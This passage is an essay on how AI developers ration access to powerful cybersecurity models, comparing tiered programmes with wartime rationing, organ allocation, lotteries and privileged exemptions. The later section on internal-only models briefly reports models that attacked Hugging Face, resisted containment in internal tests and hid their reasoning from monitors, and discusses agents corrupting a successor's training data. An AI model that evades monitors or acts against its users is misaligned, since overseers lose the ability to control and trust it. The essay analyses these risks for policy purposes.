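Anthropic may not have been to blame. It had briefed CISA on the model's abilities, and the White House's national cyber director was negotiating access for civilian agencies. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff, and Axios could not establish whether the upheaval had slowed it down. The agency got full access about two months after the launch, according to Defense One, but the White House had still not told it clearly how to use the model. (The European Union's cybersecurity agency also had to wait until the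 June expansion, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) noted, citing the *Financial Times*.)

Neither Anthropic nor CISA would comment to Axios in April. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Trump administration at the time, so a suspicious observer could easily attribute CISA's lack of access to a grudge, when the agency may only have been slow. A published rule would at least have shown whether CISA was eligible.

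### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Individuals could pass an automated identity check to get fewer refusals in security work. Teams that needed a more permissive model could "express interest" in an invite-only scheme.

In April, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It wrote that its mechanisms "avoid arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use", and that it would rely on identity checks and increasingly automate the decisions. Fouad Matin, who works on cybersecurity at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in the field, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

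In the same announcement, OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, the most permissive model, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had joined the wider programme. Eight were large banks or investment firms. Five were also among Glasswing's named partners, even though OpenAI had invited applications and the company behind Glasswing had chosen its own partners. The 17 may not be typical, since launch announcements tend to feature famous customers.

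In *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI based its access tiers on trust, "mission need" and defensive impact. It gave high priority to companies that protect thousands or millions of other users, and chose finance as the first industry. Many small hospitals and water utilities can't run such models themselves, so OpenAI planned to reach them through intermediaries such as security contractors. These priorities are sensible, but setting them means deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves first, which OpenAI had said it did not think appropriate.

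In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers under its Daybreak brand. Security teams could apply for Daybreak Blue, which loosens the safeguards on general models. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that The Stack said was only for "those in the inner circle". OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of advanced requests, such as chaining several software flaws into one attack. The general model completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue.

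Passing the open identity check gave applicants almost no extra access for that kind of work. Most defenders don't need to build attacks, and Blue is meant for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. But a tester who needs the advanced functions has to get into a selective programme, even though OpenAI describes access as broad.

OpenAI currently judges applications on identity and trust, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It can check identity with a passport, but it has to use judgement to assess an applicant's contribution to the ecosystem. OpenAI says that some individuals may have access to Red "as an exception", but individuals can't apply for it, so an independent researcher who learns of these exceptions has no way to request one.

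Some users raised these objections as soon as OpenAI's April announcement reached the discussion site Hacker News. One commenter argued that identity checks serve "to favor friends and exclude enemies". Another mocked the promise of "democratized access" alongside a limited set of organisations. A third called the requirement reasonable and said the check took about a minute. A few anonymous comments can't show how common these views were, but they do show that people were judging the identity check and the selective top tier separately.

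Anthropic, meanwhile, moved towards applications. In October, it put Glasswing's members into the top tier of an expanded scheme with published requirements, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out in detail. The two companies' rules at the end of 2026 look like this:

| Tier | Who can qualify | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, description of security work, basic account security |
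| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Listed proofs of security-testing work, stronger security controls |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Case-by-case review with the US government |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity, risk, intended use, value to wider security |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations, with a few individual exceptions | The same factors |
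| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations already in Daybreak Red | Separate approval |

Anthropic's middle tier has the most informative rules. A testing firm can qualify with any one of several credentials, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without these can instead show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work. Anthropic keeps some discretion, warning that matching these descriptions "doesn't guarantee approval". But an applicant can see roughly what its application lacks, which nobody outside Glasswing could do in April.

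### Why places are scarce

Many organisations can use the same AI model at once, unlike donated organs or rationed butter, where one person's use leaves less for others. A developer that offers only a few places therefore owes people an explanation for the limit.

Computing power is one limit, and reviewers' time is another. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but says that high demand is making reviews take longer. Both limits should ease as the developer buys chips and hires staff. The limit that doesn't ease with money is the danger of a leak, which grows with every organisation that has access. If each one has an independent chance *r* of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations is

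1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

With *r* at 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a leak is about 5% for 50 organisations, 18% for 200 and 63% for 1,000. The calculation treats all organisations as equally careful, so a developer that admits careful applicants first can offer more places at the same risk. It also leaves out weaknesses in the developer's own security that choosing different partners would not fix. According to Tech Brew's summary of a Bloomberg report, members of an online chat group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it by guessing its web address.

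A developer can reduce the competition for access by sharing a model's results without sharing the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a list of flaws or a suggested patch. The customer never writes a prompt, so an attacker posing as a customer can do much less with the model. In the earlier inequality, such products raise *H*, the value of the best lawful substitute, and give people without direct access less reason to evade the restriction.

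The hospital engineer would gain from this, but perhaps not much. Anthropic's own scanning product checks code that the customer owns, but a hospital mostly runs software bought from other companies. She would have to wait for her suppliers, or for a security contractor whose product uses the model.

### Rules for allocating scarce places

Doctors and ethicists have argued about who should get scarce goods for much longer than AI developers have. The bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel compared eight principles in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009). Two treat everybody equally: a lottery, and first come, first served. Two favour people who are badly off, by putting the sickest or the youngest first. Two aim for the greatest total benefit, counted in lives or in years of life. The last two favour people who will be useful to others,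 or who have been useful in the past.

Persad and colleagues concluded that none of the eight principles was enough by itself. Saving the most lives, for example, leaves out how the benefits are spread, and a lottery leaves out everything except chance. They proposed combining five principles: youngest first, the patient's prognosis, saving the most lives, a lottery, and, in some emergencies, usefulness to others. Age is irrelevant when a company wants a cybersecurity model, but several of their arguments also apply to AI access.

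The hospital engineer would probably choose to allocate access by need, giving priority to organisations that face serious attacks and have few other defences. This rule might also reduce evasion more than others, because the people with the greatest need have the largest *G* in the inequality, and giving them access removes them from the excluded group. But applicants have a strong incentive to exaggerate their need, and the neediest, such as a hospital without a single security specialist, may also be the least able to guard the model or use it well.

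Glasswing mostly gave access according to a different rule, the ability to protect others. This resembles both saving the most lives and favouring people who will be useful. Persad and colleagues warned that decision-makers can abuse the usefulness principle when they choose which occupations to favour. A developer can do the same when it ranks industries, particularly if its best customers are in the industry it ranks first. OpenAI had a public-interest reason for starting with finance, which is a prime target for attackers and important to economic stability, but banks are also profitable clients. Publishing the estimated number of people that each sector protects would help outsiders judge whether public interest or profit mattered more.

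Credentials are more useful for deciding who qualifies for access than for ranking those who qualify. They can confirm an applicant's identity, that she does security work and that her employer protects its accounts. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) links more permissive models to stronger versions of these checks, including logins that resist phishing. Such checks don't establish whether a qualified bank should get access before a qualified hospital. Credentials also cost money and take time to earn, so strictly requiring certain certificates can exclude a skilled researcher who learned the trade without taking exams.

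Queues look neutral and require little information about applicants. Persad and colleagues objected that they favour the wealthy, the powerful and the well connected, who hear about an opportunity early and have time to pursue it. A large company with a government-affairs office can apply within an hour of an announcement, while the hospital engineer may read about it the following week. Any application system becomes partly a queue when reviewers fall behind.

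Neither developer openly sells places to the highest bidder, and OpenAI says a purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak. But price still excludes some people who qualify. Once the credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that Mythos Preview read and $125 per million it wrote. A scan that read 200 million tokens and wrote 20 million would cost $7,500, which would be a much greater burden for a rural clinic than for a bank. Subsidies can correct for this, and in September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services.

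Members may also have to share data in return for access. In the autumn, OpenAI told some Daybreak Blue users that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. Users feared that they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. OpenAI then said that they could still opt out of model training and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). Even a fair rule for allocating access can lose acceptance if the people who get access find that the terms have changed.

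The remaining rule, a lottery, is hard to corrupt and treats equally qualified applicants equally. It also has obvious faults, which depend on how the developer designs the draw.

### Wartime food rationing

The British government rationed food from January 1940 and lifted the last controls in 1954. Its slogan was "fair shares", and its basic rule was an equal weekly amount of each rationed food for nearly everybody, rich or poor, with extras for groups such as young children, pregnant women and some manual workers. The government also controlled prices so that people could afford their share.

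Many people still broke the rules, but mostly in petty ways, according to the historian Mark Roodhouse's *Black Market Britain* (2013). A shopkeeper might keep something under the counter for a regular customer, for example. People excused small breaches that seemed fair to them and condemned large-scale profiteering, so their sense of fairness limited the black market but didn't eliminate it. A security engineer who lets a colleague use her account to check one urgent flaw might excuse herself in the same way, and would be offended if a developer compared her to someone who sells logins.

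Fairness helped hold the system together, but so did enforcement and the war. Households had to register with particular shops, and inspectors prosecuted offenders. In the inequality, *C*, *p*, *S* and *L* were all substantial. Ina Zweiniger-Bargielowska's history *Austerity in Britain* (2000) argues that public consent weakened when shortages and controls continued after 1945. The principle of equal shares had not changed much, but the emergency that justified the sacrifice had passed. This is some evidence against relying on a fair allocation rule alone, since people may stop accepting even an equal share of a restriction once they stop believing in the reason for it.

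The wartime system also didn't count restaurant meals against a customer's rations, so people with money could eat out and keep their full allowance at home. After complaints, the government limited the price of a restaurant meal to five shillings in 1942. The rule for groceries was equal, but the public judged it partly by what the rich could buy elsewhere. A developer should expect people to judge its access rules in a similar way if it sets strict criteria for a model but lets a favoured customer get the same results through a separate contract.

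### The German transplant scandal

Published criteria can also fail when they are applied to false information. In 2012, Germans learned that doctors at several transplant centres had manipulated the waiting list for livers. A patient's place depended largely on a score that used laboratory results to estimate how soon the patient would die without a transplant. Some doctors altered the data or reported dialysis that had not happened, which made their own patients appear sicker and moved them ahead of people at other hospitals.

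The number of deceased organ donors in Germany fell 27%, from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013, according to the foundation that coordinates donation there. The usual explanation is that the scandal destroyed public trust. If that is right, the case shows a danger that surveys of rejected applicants would miss, because the people who withdrew were potential donors and their families, not patients competing for livers. The system needed their voluntary help, much as an AI developer needs the help of researchers who report jailbreaks.

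The decline has other possible causes, however. Donor numbers had already dropped between 2010 and 2011, before the scandal. *Decline in Organ Donation in Germany* (Schulte et al., 2018) analysed hospital records and found that the number of potential donors rose by about 14% between 2010 and 2015, while hospitals reported a smaller share of them to the foundation. It therefore attributed the long decline mainly to hospitals' failure to identify and report donors. The scandal may have made hospital staff more reluctant, but public mistrust probably doesn't explain all of the 27% decline.

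The German case is stronger evidence about cheating than about trust. The doctors could cheat without changing the rule because they controlled the information that went into it. AI access programmes have the same weakness where they let applicants vouch for themselves. Anthropic asks organisations to "attest" that they have certain security controls. It prefers evidence of expertise that it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Random audits of successful applicants would protect the rest of the process. Germany introduced stricter controls after the scandal and made it a crime to falsify waiting-list data.

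### Lotteries and reserved places

Several American hospitals faced a shortage of the antiviral drug remdesivir in 2020, when many patients had similar medical claims to it. A model policy from a University of Pittsburgh team led by the critical-care doctor Douglas White proposed a weighted lottery. It gave essential workers and people from disadvantaged areas a 25% higher chance than the general community, and it halved the usual chance for patients whom doctors expected to die within a year from another illness. Hospitals in the university's health system used a lottery of this kind.

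New patients arrived every day, so the hospitals couldn't hold a single draw for everyone. They estimated how many courses of the drug and how many eligible patients to expect, set the odds from those estimates, and held a separate draw for each patient on arrival. A developer could likewise hold a separate draw for each application, so that nobody gains by applying in the first hour. The hospitals showed that a weighted lottery is practical, even under pressure. Their example provides little evidence about compliance, because a patient who lost could not easily get remdesivir elsewhere.

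Besides weights, another way to favour a group is a reserve, which sets aside some places for that group and leaves the rest open to everyone. The economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez developed reserves for medical rationing in *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (2020). Many hospitals had planned to rank patients by a single points score, which requires putting need, usefulness and every other value on one scale. With a reserve, a hospital can fill some places by one principle and others by another.

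Suppose 4,000 qualified organisations want 1,000 places, and 1,500 of them are small operators, such as local hospitals and water companies. A plain lottery would give every applicant a 25% chance. The developer instead reserves 400 places for small operators and leaves 600 open to all.

If the reserved places are drawn first, 400 small operators win places and the remaining 1,100 enter the open draw with the 2,500 other applicants. The open draw then has 3,600 applicants for 600 places, so each has a one in six chance. About 183 more small operators win, which gives small operators an overall chance of 38.9% (583 of 1,500), compared with 16.7% for the other applicants.

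If the developer instead draws the open places first, all 4,000 applicants compete for 600 places, so each has a 15% chance, and about 225 small operators win. The remaining 1,275 small operators then compete for the 400 reserved places. In total, 625 small operators get access, or 41.7% of them, compared with 15% of the other applicants. The reserve is the same size, but changing the order of the draws moves about 42 places from the other applicants to small operators.

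The difference arises because, when the reserved draw comes first, small operators who win places in it no longer compete for the open ones. When the open draw comes first, some small operators win open places and leave the reserve for those who lost. To get the same result with the reserved draw first, the developer would have to increase the reserve from 400 places to about 471.

Both calculations assume a fresh draw for each set of places. Giving each applicant one random number to use throughout would save effort, but it changes the result drastically if the reserved places are filled first. The 400 small operators with the best numbers take those places, leaving only small operators with worse numbers to compete for the open ones. In this example, the other applicants would win nearly all 600 open places.

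| Method | Small operators' chance | Others' chance | Places for small operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery | 25% | 25% | 375 |
| Weighted lottery, 25% higher chance for small operators | 28.6% | 22.9% | 429 |
| Reserved places first, one number throughout | 26.7% | 24% | 400 |
| Reserved places first, fresh draws | 38.9% | 16.7% | 583 |
| Open places first | 41.7% | 15% | 625 |

A developer could announce "400 places reserved for small operators" and give them anywhere from 400 to 625 places, depending on the order of the draw. With 400, small operators would do barely better than in a plain lottery. Choosing the order is therefore a decision about distributive fairness, although it looks like a technical detail.

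For years, Boston reserved half of the places at each school for children who lived within walking distance, but filled those places first. *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) showed that this order largely cancelled the intended advantage. Parents for and against the reserve had been arguing about a policy that did much less than they thought. Once the city understood this, it abolished the reserve.

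In 2019 the US government changed the order of its H-1B work visa lottery to favor people with advanced degrees from American universities. It issues 65,000 ordinary H-1B visas each year and another 20,000 for these graduates. Officials had been drawing the advanced-degree visas first. They switched to drawing the ordinary visas first, with everyone included, and expected up to 5,340 more of these graduates to win, an increase of 16%. The quotas stayed the same, and few people outside immigration law would have seen why the new order mattered.

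A developer that reserves places for a favoured group should publish the number of reserved places, the order of the draws and each group's resulting chances. It should also define the favoured group tightly, because otherwise a large company may apply through a small subsidiary.

### When a lottery is wrong

A lottery is fair when applicants have roughly equal claims, but some claims are plainly stronger than others. If one of the 4,000 applicants maintains an operating system that protects 50 million people, a plain lottery has a 75% chance of excluding that applicant. Guaranteeing it a place would reduce everyone else's chance from 25% to about 24.98%. The hospital engineer would lose almost nothing and might benefit from the maintainer's fixes. A developer that insisted on a draw here would put the appearance of equality ahead of the people the programme exists to protect.

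The exception is hard to keep small, because every large applicant will say it protects millions of people. A hundred guaranteed places would cut the other applicants' chance of access to about 23%, and 500 would cut it to about 14%. The developer can limit this effect by fixing the number of guaranteed places in advance, publishing the test for them and having someone outside the company check the applicants' figures. Glasswing's estimate of 100 million people could have served as such a test if applicants had known how Anthropic calculated it.

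Lotteries are also wrong for people who have not passed a safety check, because a random draw gives a thief the same chance as a defender. Everyone must pass the same check before entering the draw. A developer also shouldn't hold a lottery when it could safely admit all the qualified applicants. That would turn people away for no reason, and people would rightly suspect that the developer wanted the model to look exclusive.

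Large organisations can gain an unfair advantage in a poorly designed lottery by entering many times. Anthropic requires a separate application for each account an organisation holds, which is harmless when applicants are chosen by criteria. But in a lottery where each entry has a 25% chance, a company that entered 20 subsidiaries would win at least one place more than 99% of the time. To prevent this, the developer would have to count the subsidiaries as one applicant.

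For many AI restrictions, a lottery is better used to decide who gets access first than who gets it at all. A developer that expects to admit 1,000 organisations every three months could put all 4,000 applicants in a random order and tell each one its date. Some would wait longer than others, but all would have access within a year. The hospital engineer could also plan around the date, provided the developer kept to it.

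## Deciding who is exempt

Queues, lotteries and published criteria decide which applicants get access, but a developer's own staff usually don't have to apply. They work with a new model before anyone else and can keep using one that the company has decided not to release. This is an exemption, which lets some people do what a restriction forbids to others. Some exemptions are unavoidable, since nobody can test a model's safeguards without using the model. But the people who make a restriction are often exempt from it, and outsiders may conclude that they don't really believe in the danger.

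A developer could therefore lose more acceptance by granting an exemption than by imposing the restriction itself. The best evidence comes from cases where governments exempted rich or powerful people from a burden everyone else had to bear.

### Buying a way out of the Civil War draft

In March 1863, during the American Civil War, Congress passed a law that let the Union army draft men. A drafted man could stay at home by hiring a substitute or paying the government $300, close to a year's wages for many labourers. Critics called the conflict "a rich man's war and a poor man's fight". When the draft reached New York City that July, rioters fought the police and soldiers for four days, and more than 100 people died.

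The fee was only one cause of the riots. Many rioters opposed emancipation and feared competition for work, and they murdered Black New Yorkers, who had nothing to do with the fee. The national figures are also hard to interpret. Over the war's four drafts, about 161,000 of the 776,000 men whose names officials drew, more than one in five, never reported. But men who feared dying in battle had reason to hide whether or not others could pay to be exempt. Of the roughly 207,000 men the army held liable to serve, about 87,000 paid the fee and 74,000 sent substitutes, leaving only 46,000 who served in person.

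In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), the political scientist Margaret Levi studied conscription in several democracies. She argued that people give "contingent consent" to a costly duty, accepting it when they trust the government and believe that other citizens are doing their share. Tyler's theory is mainly about how an authority treats the person it is dealing with, whereas in Levi's a government can treat a man courteously and still lose his consent by exempting his neighbour. The felt duty *L* in the earlier inequality would then depend partly on what other people have to do. Democracies eventually stopped selling exemptions from military service, as Levi's theory would predict, although armies also came to need more men, which could help explain the change.

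Congress abolished the $300 fee for most men in July 1864 but still let them hire substitutes. While the fee existed, nobody had much reason to pay a substitute more than that. Afterwards the price rose beyond what men of moderate means could afford, though rich men could still pay to avoid service. A developer would repeat the mistake if it closed a published scheme for paying customers but let its executives keep arranging access for favoured clients.

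Congress still let religious objectors pay the fee or work in a hospital, and it spent the fees on sick and wounded soldiers. Their exemption was based on religious belief rather than wealth, and it came with a duty.

### The Cummings effect

On May 22, 2020, during Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown, newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's senior aide, had travelled 420 km to a family estate with his child and his wife, who had suspected COVID-19. CNN (2020) noted that other prominent people who broke the rules had resigned, including Scotland's chief medical officer and the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson. Cummings kept his job, and the government defended him. The rules gave advisers no special exemption, but many people thought the government had invented one afterward.

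Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright (2020), in *The Cummings effect*, measured the reaction using 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people, collected between April 24 and June 11. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated their confidence in their government's handling of the pandemic. Those in England rated the central government, while those in Scotland and Wales rated their devolved governments, for which Cummings did not work.

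City AM's *Dominic Cummings’ lockdown trip harmed confidence in Covid-19 response* reports that confidence in the government fell by 0.4 points in England between May 21 and May 25. Scotland and Wales had no similar drop. People did not lose confidence in the health service or in supplies of food and medicine, as they might have if the whole country had become more pessimistic. By June 17, nearly four weeks after the story of Cummings’ trip broke, confidence in the government had not recovered.

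Confidence in the government rose as the lockdown began in March, fell after the government announced on May 10 that it would ease the rules in England, and then held steady until the Cummings story. People often rally to a government at the start of a crisis, so the lockdown may not have caused the rise. Even so, the government kept people's confidence while it confined them to their homes, and lost some of it by excusing Cummings.

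A participant in another survey, quoted in *Public opinion about the UK government during COVID-19*, complained that people who obeyed the rules "were not considered the same as those with influence". This complaint is close to Levi's theory. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought that the lack of any sanction had contributed to such feelings, but also that trust was already lower in England and the affair may have been a "last straw". The damage was not permanent, as *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* found that trust in England was still low that autumn but rose around the time of the third lockdown and the first vaccinations.

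The evidence on behaviour is much weaker. Fancourt and colleagues found that people were already following the guidelines less before May 22, and that the gap between England and the other two nations widened over the next three weeks. But England was also easing its lockdown sooner. *Public behaviour in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that the official slogan had changed that month from "stay at home" to the vaguer "stay alert", and that people's knowledge of the rules declined. Calcea (2020), in *Has there been a “Cummings effect” on lockdown compliance?*, found a sharp increase in driving and walking in Apple phone data but cautioned that a causal link was harder to prove.

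Anger at a privileged rule-breaker may make some people more careful. For *Public compliance and COVID-19* (2020), Jackson, Bradford and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 people in ten British cities in early June. Of those who had heard the story about Cummings, 84% thought his actions were unjustified and 68% said they were angry. People who believed they could bend the rules when they needed to reported less social distancing and tended to believe that people in power bent the rules too. But people who were angry with Cummings reported more distancing than others.

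*Social norms, social identities and the COVID‐19 pandemic* attributes the second pattern to group membership. People who saw Cummings as an outsider treated his conduct as an example to avoid. A simpler explanation is that conscientious people practise social distancing and also resent those who don't.

An experiment with 7,033 online participants casts some doubt on the group explanation. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule following*, a rule required participants to take one of two paths through a maze, although they had a strong incentive to take the other. Those who saw other people break the rule were more likely to break it, whether or not the rule-breakers belonged to their own group. However, *Why people follow rules*, which drew on 14,034 participants, describes rule-breaking as contagious but moderate. In its baseline experiments, 55% to 70% of people followed a pointless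 and costly rule while alone and anonymous, so most refused applicants would probably not start borrowing accounts just because a developer's executives had exempted themselves.

### Early vaccines for officials in Peru

Martín Vizcarra, then Peru's president, secretly received a COVID-19 vaccine in October 2020 while the Chinese manufacturer Sinopharm was still testing it in the country. *Sociodemographic Predictors Associated with the Willingness to Get Vaccinated against COVID-19* reports that 470 people received the vaccine outside the trial, including senior officials of the health and foreign ministries. Peruvians learned of this in February 2021, when many people were dying and public vaccination had barely begun.

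The AmericasBarometer, a regional opinion survey, was being conducted by phone in Peru when the story broke, so the 1,332 people interviewed beforehand can be compared with the 1,706 interviewed afterwards. The share who thought all politicians were corrupt rose from 36% to 42.6%. Support for the country's political system fell by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, while support for democracy itself did not measurably change. These are modest effects for such a blatant abuse, perhaps because most Peruvians already expected little of their politicians.

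Amaya (2023), in *It's a Matter of Trust*, used the same survey and found that trust in the national government fell by about 10 percentage points. That estimate is less reliable because it depends on 480 interviews from roughly four days either side of February 15. The first television report aired on February 10, so everyone in the "before" group could already have heard the news. The same method also produced a 4.5-point fall in support for democracy on a seven-point scale. The average score was only 4.4, so a typical respondent's score could not have fallen that far.

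According to *Panic, denial, and the search for “magic remedies”*, Peruvians widely accepted COVID-19 vaccines despite the scandal, though some were reluctant at first to take Chinese ones, partly because of it. In the Philippines, presidential guards got vaccines before the regulator had authorised any. People interviewed for *COVID-19 vaccine brand hesitancy and other challenges to vaccination in the Philippines* described queue-jumping through personal connections and a loss of confidence in health institutions, but the interviews were too few to show how large that loss was.

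A Peruvian who despised the officials still had a selfish reason to get vaccinated. The hospital engineer has no such reason to obey a restriction that keeps her from a useful model, so resentment might affect her behaviour more. But the British and Peruvian cases both suggest that privileged exemptions mainly damage trust, and that any effect on compliance is smaller or harder to detect.

### Models that only the developer's staff can use

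In November 2026, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

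An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was also responsible for its own use of models. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

The attack on Hugging Face by unreleased OpenAI models supports Anthropic's statement. Hugging Face had no access to the models and no say in how OpenAI used them. When a developer keeps a dangerous model for its own staff, outsiders can bear part of the risk and get none of the benefit.

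Those benefits can go well beyond safety testing. According to Mills, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The proof is valuable to everyone, but mathematicians at universities could not use the same model. No poll seems to have asked whether people mind this kind of exemption. Most people probably don't know it exists, so developers avoid resentment only until a scandal or leak draws attention to it.

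### Patel's proposal to release first

The most important internal use of a model is to help build the next one. In November, Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a voluntary 14-day version. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculated that the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days over six generations of models, and objected that Anthropic would not wait longer unless its competitors did.

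In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposed adding a condition that no developer use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for at least 90 days. Patel argued that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor, which would have all of the model's dangerous abilities and new ones as well. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping somebody make a bioweapon, he argued, they can't be trusted to notice a group of AI agents corrupting the training data for the next model.

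Patel would let developers add safeguards before release, including ones that make the public version refuse to do advanced AI research. Under this rule, Anthropic could have used Mythos 5 internally once Fable 5 had been public for long enough. The hospital engineer would still face the same filters. The proposal would limit how far ahead of the public a developer's staff could get, without giving the public the same capabilities.

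One reply is that internal users are fewer and better known. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would use an AI model to attempt mass murder. A public of 100 million would include about 1,000 such people, while a staff of 5,000 would have about a 5% chance of including one. The company can also check its employees' backgrounds and log what they do. A model that does whatever its user asks could therefore be far too dangerous to release to the public but reasonably safe for staff to use.

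This answers part of Patel's argument well. Patel claims that before letting a model build its successor, a developer must solve every problem it would have to solve before public release. That is too strong, because a developer doesn't need to stop millions of strangers from jailbreaking a model that only its employees can reach.

But limiting access to a small staff offers little protection against a model that acts against its users' wishes. Agents working inside the company may have access to its training systems, which the public does not. Mills's sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning from monitors. If a developer withholds a model because it might act against its users' wishes, Patel is right that building a successor is among the worst uses for it.

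Another reply is that release can't be undone, but irreversibility is a reason for caution about both uses and doesn't show which should come first. A developer that switches off a model running on its own computers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, can't take back a pathogen design or a working exploit that a user obtained the day before. A successor with hidden faults might also do permanent damage.

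Ninety days of public release without trouble might also be weaker evidence of safety than Patel hopes. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found the essay persuasive overall but doubted that such a release would be strong evidence that a model could safely build its successor. The doubt is greater if the public version refuses to do AI research, because users would then never test the model on that task. Counting the ninety days from release would also give developers a reason to release sooner, which could mean less time spent on safeguards.

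Without some rule, though, the gap in access between staff and the public will probably grow. Preparing a model for release takes time that a developer could spend on the next one. AdamYedidia quotes Patel, who cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own use made up roughly a third of all Claude usage, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. As that share rises, a company depends less on its customers and has less reason to give them its best model.

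### Equal access for outside researchers

Some AI safety researchers propose a narrower remedy, which is to give outside safety researchers and auditors the same access as the companies' staff. They could look for dangers the staff had missed without the model first being released to the public. If there were a fifth as many outsiders as employees with access, and they were equally careful, the chance of a leak would rise by only about a fifth.

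Outside researchers need more than an account to have equal access. They may get a model months after the developer's staff do, with filters that block their experiments, or at a price that limits their use. They may also be unable to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task). In the summer of 2026, vetted researchers could apply to have models refuse fewer of their cybersecurity requests, but the researchers who discussed the proposal knew of no similar programme for research on AI itself.

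Amodei has proposed something similar for a smaller group. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists "embedded evaluators with employee-like access" among Amodei's principles for legislation. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

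Evaluators inside the company can see what it leaves out, but they may not be free to publish it. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that the evaluation organisation METR spent three months embedded in Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other companies develop similar techniques. The reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers unable to judge METR's main estimate. A regulator that received the full report could at least check that the redactions hid technical secrets and not embarrassing findings.

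Giving researchers equal access would also create another privileged group. If a developer chose the researchers, it could leave out its harshest critics, and those it chose might soften their findings to keep their access. It would be better for an independent panel to select them using published criteria.

### A test for each exemption

The designer of an exemption should be able to name the risk-based reason for it, the duties attached to it and who checks those duties. A reason is risk-based if the exempt person's use is less dangerous than other people's or makes others safer. Employment, wealth and seniority are not enough. In Peru, a nurse on a COVID-19 ward would have had a good reason to get an early vaccine, while an official at the foreign ministry would not.

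The table applies the test to exemptions a developer might grant. The duties and checks are suggestions, and few developers are likely to have all of them.

| Exemption | Risk-based reason | Duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who test safeguards | They can't find faults without the full model | Isolated systems, complete logs | Embedded evaluators |
| Staff who use the model to build its successor | Few and known users, but no good reason if the model is hard to control | Waiting period, limits on the model's access to training systems | A regulator that sees unredacted findings |
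| Staff who use it for ordinary work | Usually none | Use the public version instead | Auditors, who publish the amount of internal use |
| Outside safety researchers | They may find dangers that staff miss | The same security rules as staff | An independent panel for selection, the developer for security |
| Organisations that defend networks | They protect many other people | Fix and report flaws, guard accounts | An outside auditor |

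The developer should publish its answers, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. It should also give each exemption an end date, so that someone has to justify it again as the model ages and competitors catch up.

A developer could most easily give up the exemption for ordinary work. Its lawyers and salespeople rarely need an unfiltered model, and neither do most of its programmers. If they had to use the public version, they would run into the same mistaken refusals as the hospital engineer, and the people able to fix the filter would hear about the refusals from their own colleagues.

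## Refusing, explaining and hearing appeals

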